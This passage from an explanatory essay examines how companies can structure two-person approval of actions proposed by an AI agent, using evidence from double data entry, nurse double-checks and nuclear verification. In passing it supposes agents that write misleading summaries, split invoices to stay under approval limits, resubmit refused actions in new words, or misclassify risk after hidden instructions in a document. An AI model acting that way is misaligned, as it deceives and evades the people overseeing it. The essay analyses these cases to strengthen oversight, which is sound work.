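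Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than not checking. People tend to see the number they expect, and a tired reader can look down a column without taking anything in, but retyping a number requires reading it. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the retyping and how much from the computer's comparison, because people who checked by eye had neither.

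The gains in accuracy did not come from adding a person. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method, although it was slower than the alternatives. Students who read the data aloud alone were often much more accurate than those who did so with a partner. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examined four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, double entry is better than the alternatives whether one person types everything twice or two people type it once each.

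The advantage looks smaller outside these experiments. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled published error rates and found 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different projects, and teams that use double entry may be more careful in other ways. In the same review, the error rate for finding information in medical records was 6.57%, more than twenty times the rate for single entry.

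Most approvals are more like searching a medical record than like typing, and for that kind of work the case for having the second person start afresh is much weaker. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) reports a trial in which 26 pairs of people extracted data from medical articles. When one person extracted the data and the other verified it, 16% of the items were wrong, compared with 15% when both extracted the data separately and then settled their differences. Separate extraction took an average of 142 minutes per study and verification about 90, according to an earlier report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*.

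The most likely reason for the difference is that typing errors are mostly slips, whereas two careful readers can misread an ambiguous article in the same way. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted results from drug trials and from trials of other treatments. Their error rates per trial were 65% for the drug trials and 60% for the others, and a round of double-checking reduced these only to 45% and 40%.

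The 2019 trial concluded that separate extraction may be necessary only for complex items. This fits the idea that a verifier can easily confirm a simple number but may too readily accept someone else's reading of a confusing result. Two separate readings of a confusing result may still be wrong.

A second approver should probably work out the answer afresh when a reliable record contains it, as with the payee and amount of a payment. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that a second nurse finish their own check before looking at the first nurse's. In an approval queue, the software could show the second approver blank fields for the payee, account and amount, and reveal the agent's entries only after he has filled them in. He would then have to look up the account number, whereas he could click "approve" without looking at anything.

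It is harder to check whether anyone still needs a database, and there may be no single record that shows this. Before reading the agent's reasons for deleting the database, the second approver could list the teams that might use the data and ask one of them. This seems sensible, but the data-entry experiments provide little evidence for it.

### A large payment to a changed bank account

Suppose the retailer's agent also handles invoices, and proposes to pay $400,000 into a supplier's new bank account. The agent notes in its summary that the supplier recently changed banks. It learned this from an email, which could be genuine or could have come from a thief.

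In scheme A, both approvers read the summary and decide. In scheme B, the first approver does the same, but the second starts with the original contract and purchase order. Before seeing the proposal, he writes down whom the company owes, how much, and which account it should pay.

Assume the same figures as in the earlier example of a misleading summary, which hid the fault in 10% of cases and left each approver to miss 20% of the rest. The results for 100 bad payments are:

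| | Fault hidden by the summary (10) | Other faults (90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver misses | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Both miss, scheme A | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| Both miss, scheme B | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The joint miss rate falls from 13.6% to 5.6%. All of the improvement comes from the ten payments with a misleading summary, because the second approver now has a chance to catch them.

The calculation assumes that the approvers' errors are independent apart from the summary. They probably aren't, but the benefit of scheme B doesn't depend on that assumption. If their errors on the other 90 payments had a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rates would be 20.8% and 12.8%, still 8 points apart.

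Whether the original records are right matters much more. If the agent has already copied the thief's account number into the supplier file, a second approver who checks that file will find the number he is supposed to question. If the records share the fault in half of the ten hidden cases, the joint miss rate in scheme B rises to 9.6%. The company should therefore choose a source that the agent can't edit and that existed before the request.

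The 5.6% figure also holds only if the second approver is as good at spotting a hidden fault from the records as an ordinary one, and if he refuses when his answer differs from the agent's. He might instead assume the contract is out of date.

Sometimes he would be correct. When a supplier really changes banks, its new account won't match the one in the contract, so refusing every mismatch would block all payments to such suppliers. He needs a way to tell real changes from false ones, such as phoning the supplier on the number in the contract. The number in the email would connect him to whoever sent it.

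If both approvers started from the records, the joint miss rate would fall to 4% on the same assumptions, but neither approver would be likely to notice a fault in the records. Having one approver work from each source gives up a little accuracy in the example for protection against a bad source.

### What it costs to keep approvers apart

If the retailer used scheme B for 10,000 payments a year, 100 of them bad, it would stop about 8 more bad payments than with scheme A. At 15 minutes for each lookup, the second approver would spend 2,500 extra hours a year, or more than 300 hours for each extra bad payment stopped. That time is clearly worth spending if the payments are around $400,000 each, but not if they are around $200.

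If the company asks for separate checks but doesn't allow time for them, people will find a quicker way to produce two signatures. The nurses observed in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* needed two signatures for each drug but lacked the people and the time, so they fell back on primed checks. Some also thought a familiar drug didn't need a second check. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

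Separation can also deprive the second approver of useful context. For example, if he can't see that the first approver has already phoned the supplier, he will phone again. AWS's guidance for companies that run agents, *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action, and recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. But the agent's reasoning can mislead both approvers if they both start from it. The company can avoid most of this conflict by having the second approver record what he expects before he sees the agent's reasoning and his colleague's notes, and then decide. The log keeps his first answer, so an auditor can see whether the extra context changed his mind.

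### Choosing people who make different mistakes

Jennifer Corbett and Jaap Munneke tested whether it helps to pair people whose errors differ. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, 16 people with no security experience saw images of nine objects for half a second each and judged whether a target was present. Averaging the judgments of two people who never interacted improved detection and reduced false alarms. The researchers then paired people whose judgments on a simple search task were least alike, and these pairs did better at finding weapons in a separate task.

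This suggests that a company could use one set of test cases to choose pairs for other work. But the experiment was small, and half a second is much less time than an approver has. The researchers also averaged the two judgments, whereas a four-eyes rule gives each person a veto. A company therefore shouldn't expect a second approver to reduce false blocks, however different the two people are.

Choosing a second approver from another department can remove several shared causes. For the deletion, an accountant would bring different knowledge, a different manager and no stake in the storage bill. She might not understand the command, but the engineer can check that. Her approval would be worth much less on a code change, where she could only trust the engineer. Rotating approvers among engineers on one team would remove fewer of these causes, because they would probably all know the same things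 about the database.

Individual feedback, which prevented loafing in the plant simulations, is most useful once the approver has somewhere better to look than the agent's summary.

### When one approver is enough

AWS advises companies to match the approval to the risk. Under its guidance, an agent can read data without approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need a stricter check, which may or may not involve a second person. AWS also warns against letting a language model alone decide which actions are risky, since hidden instructions in a document could cause it to classify a dangerous action as routine. Fixed rules are safer, but a rule that requires two approvals above $10,000 should apply to the total paid to the same account, or the agent could stay below the limit by splitting an invoice.

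The argument for limiting second approvals is that people stop taking them seriously when there are too many. Watson and Sides saw this at a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become superficial and staff had also come to think less of other safety-critical checks.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospital units for newborn babies, seems to suggest the opposite. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs during preparation, 24 reported five or more errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that double-checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that had no double check. But checking only high-risk drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none. Units that had more errors, or reported them more honestly, may have introduced checks for their riskiest drugs in response. The survey is a reason to monitor what happens after removing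 second checks, but only a weak reason to keep them all.

Under the nuclear guide, a component may not need independent verification if setting it wrongly would have no effect on the system, or if an operator would know about the mistake immediately. Similarly, the retailer doesn't need two people to approve a spelling correction that anyone can see and reverse.

A company can also make a serious action reversible instead of adding an approver. The retailer could block access to the old database for 13 months before erasing it. When the finance team prepared the tax return, it would notice the data was missing and have access restored. This would catch the mistake even if both approvers had missed it, though the retailer would have to pay for another year of storage. The same approach wouldn't work for the $400,000, because a thief would transfer the money elsewhere within hours.

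For payments, one well-informed approver with an automatic rule may do better than two people reading a summary. Suppose a single approver works from the original records and misses 20% of bad payments, compared with 13.6% in scheme A. If an automatic rule stops a third of the bad payments she would miss, the rate falls to 13.3%, with half as many people. To match scheme B, the rule would have to stop 72% of the bad payments she would miss. A rule that holds every first payment to a new account might achieve this if account changes are the main danger, but it would not stop an inflated invoice from a regular supplier.

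Automatic rules also raise false alarms. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data* compared electronic checks with random re-checks of questionnaires. Of 416 ages the electronic check flagged, 11 were real mistakes, compared with 1 of 800 ages checked at random. The electronic check found mistakes at a much higher rate, but about 97% of the ages it flagged were correct. People who deal with such alarms all day could easily start dismissing them.

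Some direct evidence also suggests that one person can check an AI system's work adequately. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting 9,341 pieces of data from 63 medical studies. When a language model extracted the data and one person verified it, 9.0% of the items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models were early versions of Claude, so current ones would probably do better. However, the most common error under both methods was a missed item, and the retailer lost its tax records because of a missing fact.

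All this concerns honest mistakes. If a single approver could steal by approving a payment alone, the company still needs a second person.

### When the approvers disagree

Separate checks produce more disagreements, and a company that settles them badly can lose much of the checks' value. Under the nuclear guide, a verifier who finds something wrong must stop, change nothing and tell the supervisor, because the mistake could be the verifier's own. The supervisor then settles the matter, for instance by physically checking the valve.

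The approvers shouldn't settle a disagreement just by finding an answer they can both accept. In the 2019 experiment, whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made their two versions match each other, sometimes by introducing a new mistake. Barchard and colleagues suggest focusing on the original data sheet and perhaps giving the mismatches to a new person. For the payment, that means checking the contract or asking the supplier, no matter which approver sounds more confident.

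Letting a third person break ties between two approvers turns a veto into a majority vote. Suppose the retailer does this for all 10,000 actions, with approvers who each independently miss 20% of bad actions and block 5% of good ones. About 890 more good actions would go ahead, but the number of bad actions that go ahead would rise from 4 to 10.4. The tiebreaker therefore makes sense only if a bad action does less than about 140 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If the third person instead investigates each dispute and gets 1 in 50 wrong, fewer than 5 bad actions go ahead and nearly all the good ones still do.

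A third person who reads the same summary is unlikely to settle a disagreement between two approvers well. In the experiments on human tiebreakers, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker sided with the first person less than half the time. Whoever settles the dispute should know what each approver found and have access to the original records. The action should stay blocked until the dispute is settled. AWS also recommends blocking the action by default when nobody responds in time.

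The company must also keep the agent from proposing a refused action again in different words. A bad action has a 4% chance of getting past two independent approvers. If the agent can submit it five times, to new approvers who don't know about the earlier refusals, that chance rises to about 18%. The company should therefore record each refusal and the reason for it with the affected account or database, where the next approvers will see it.
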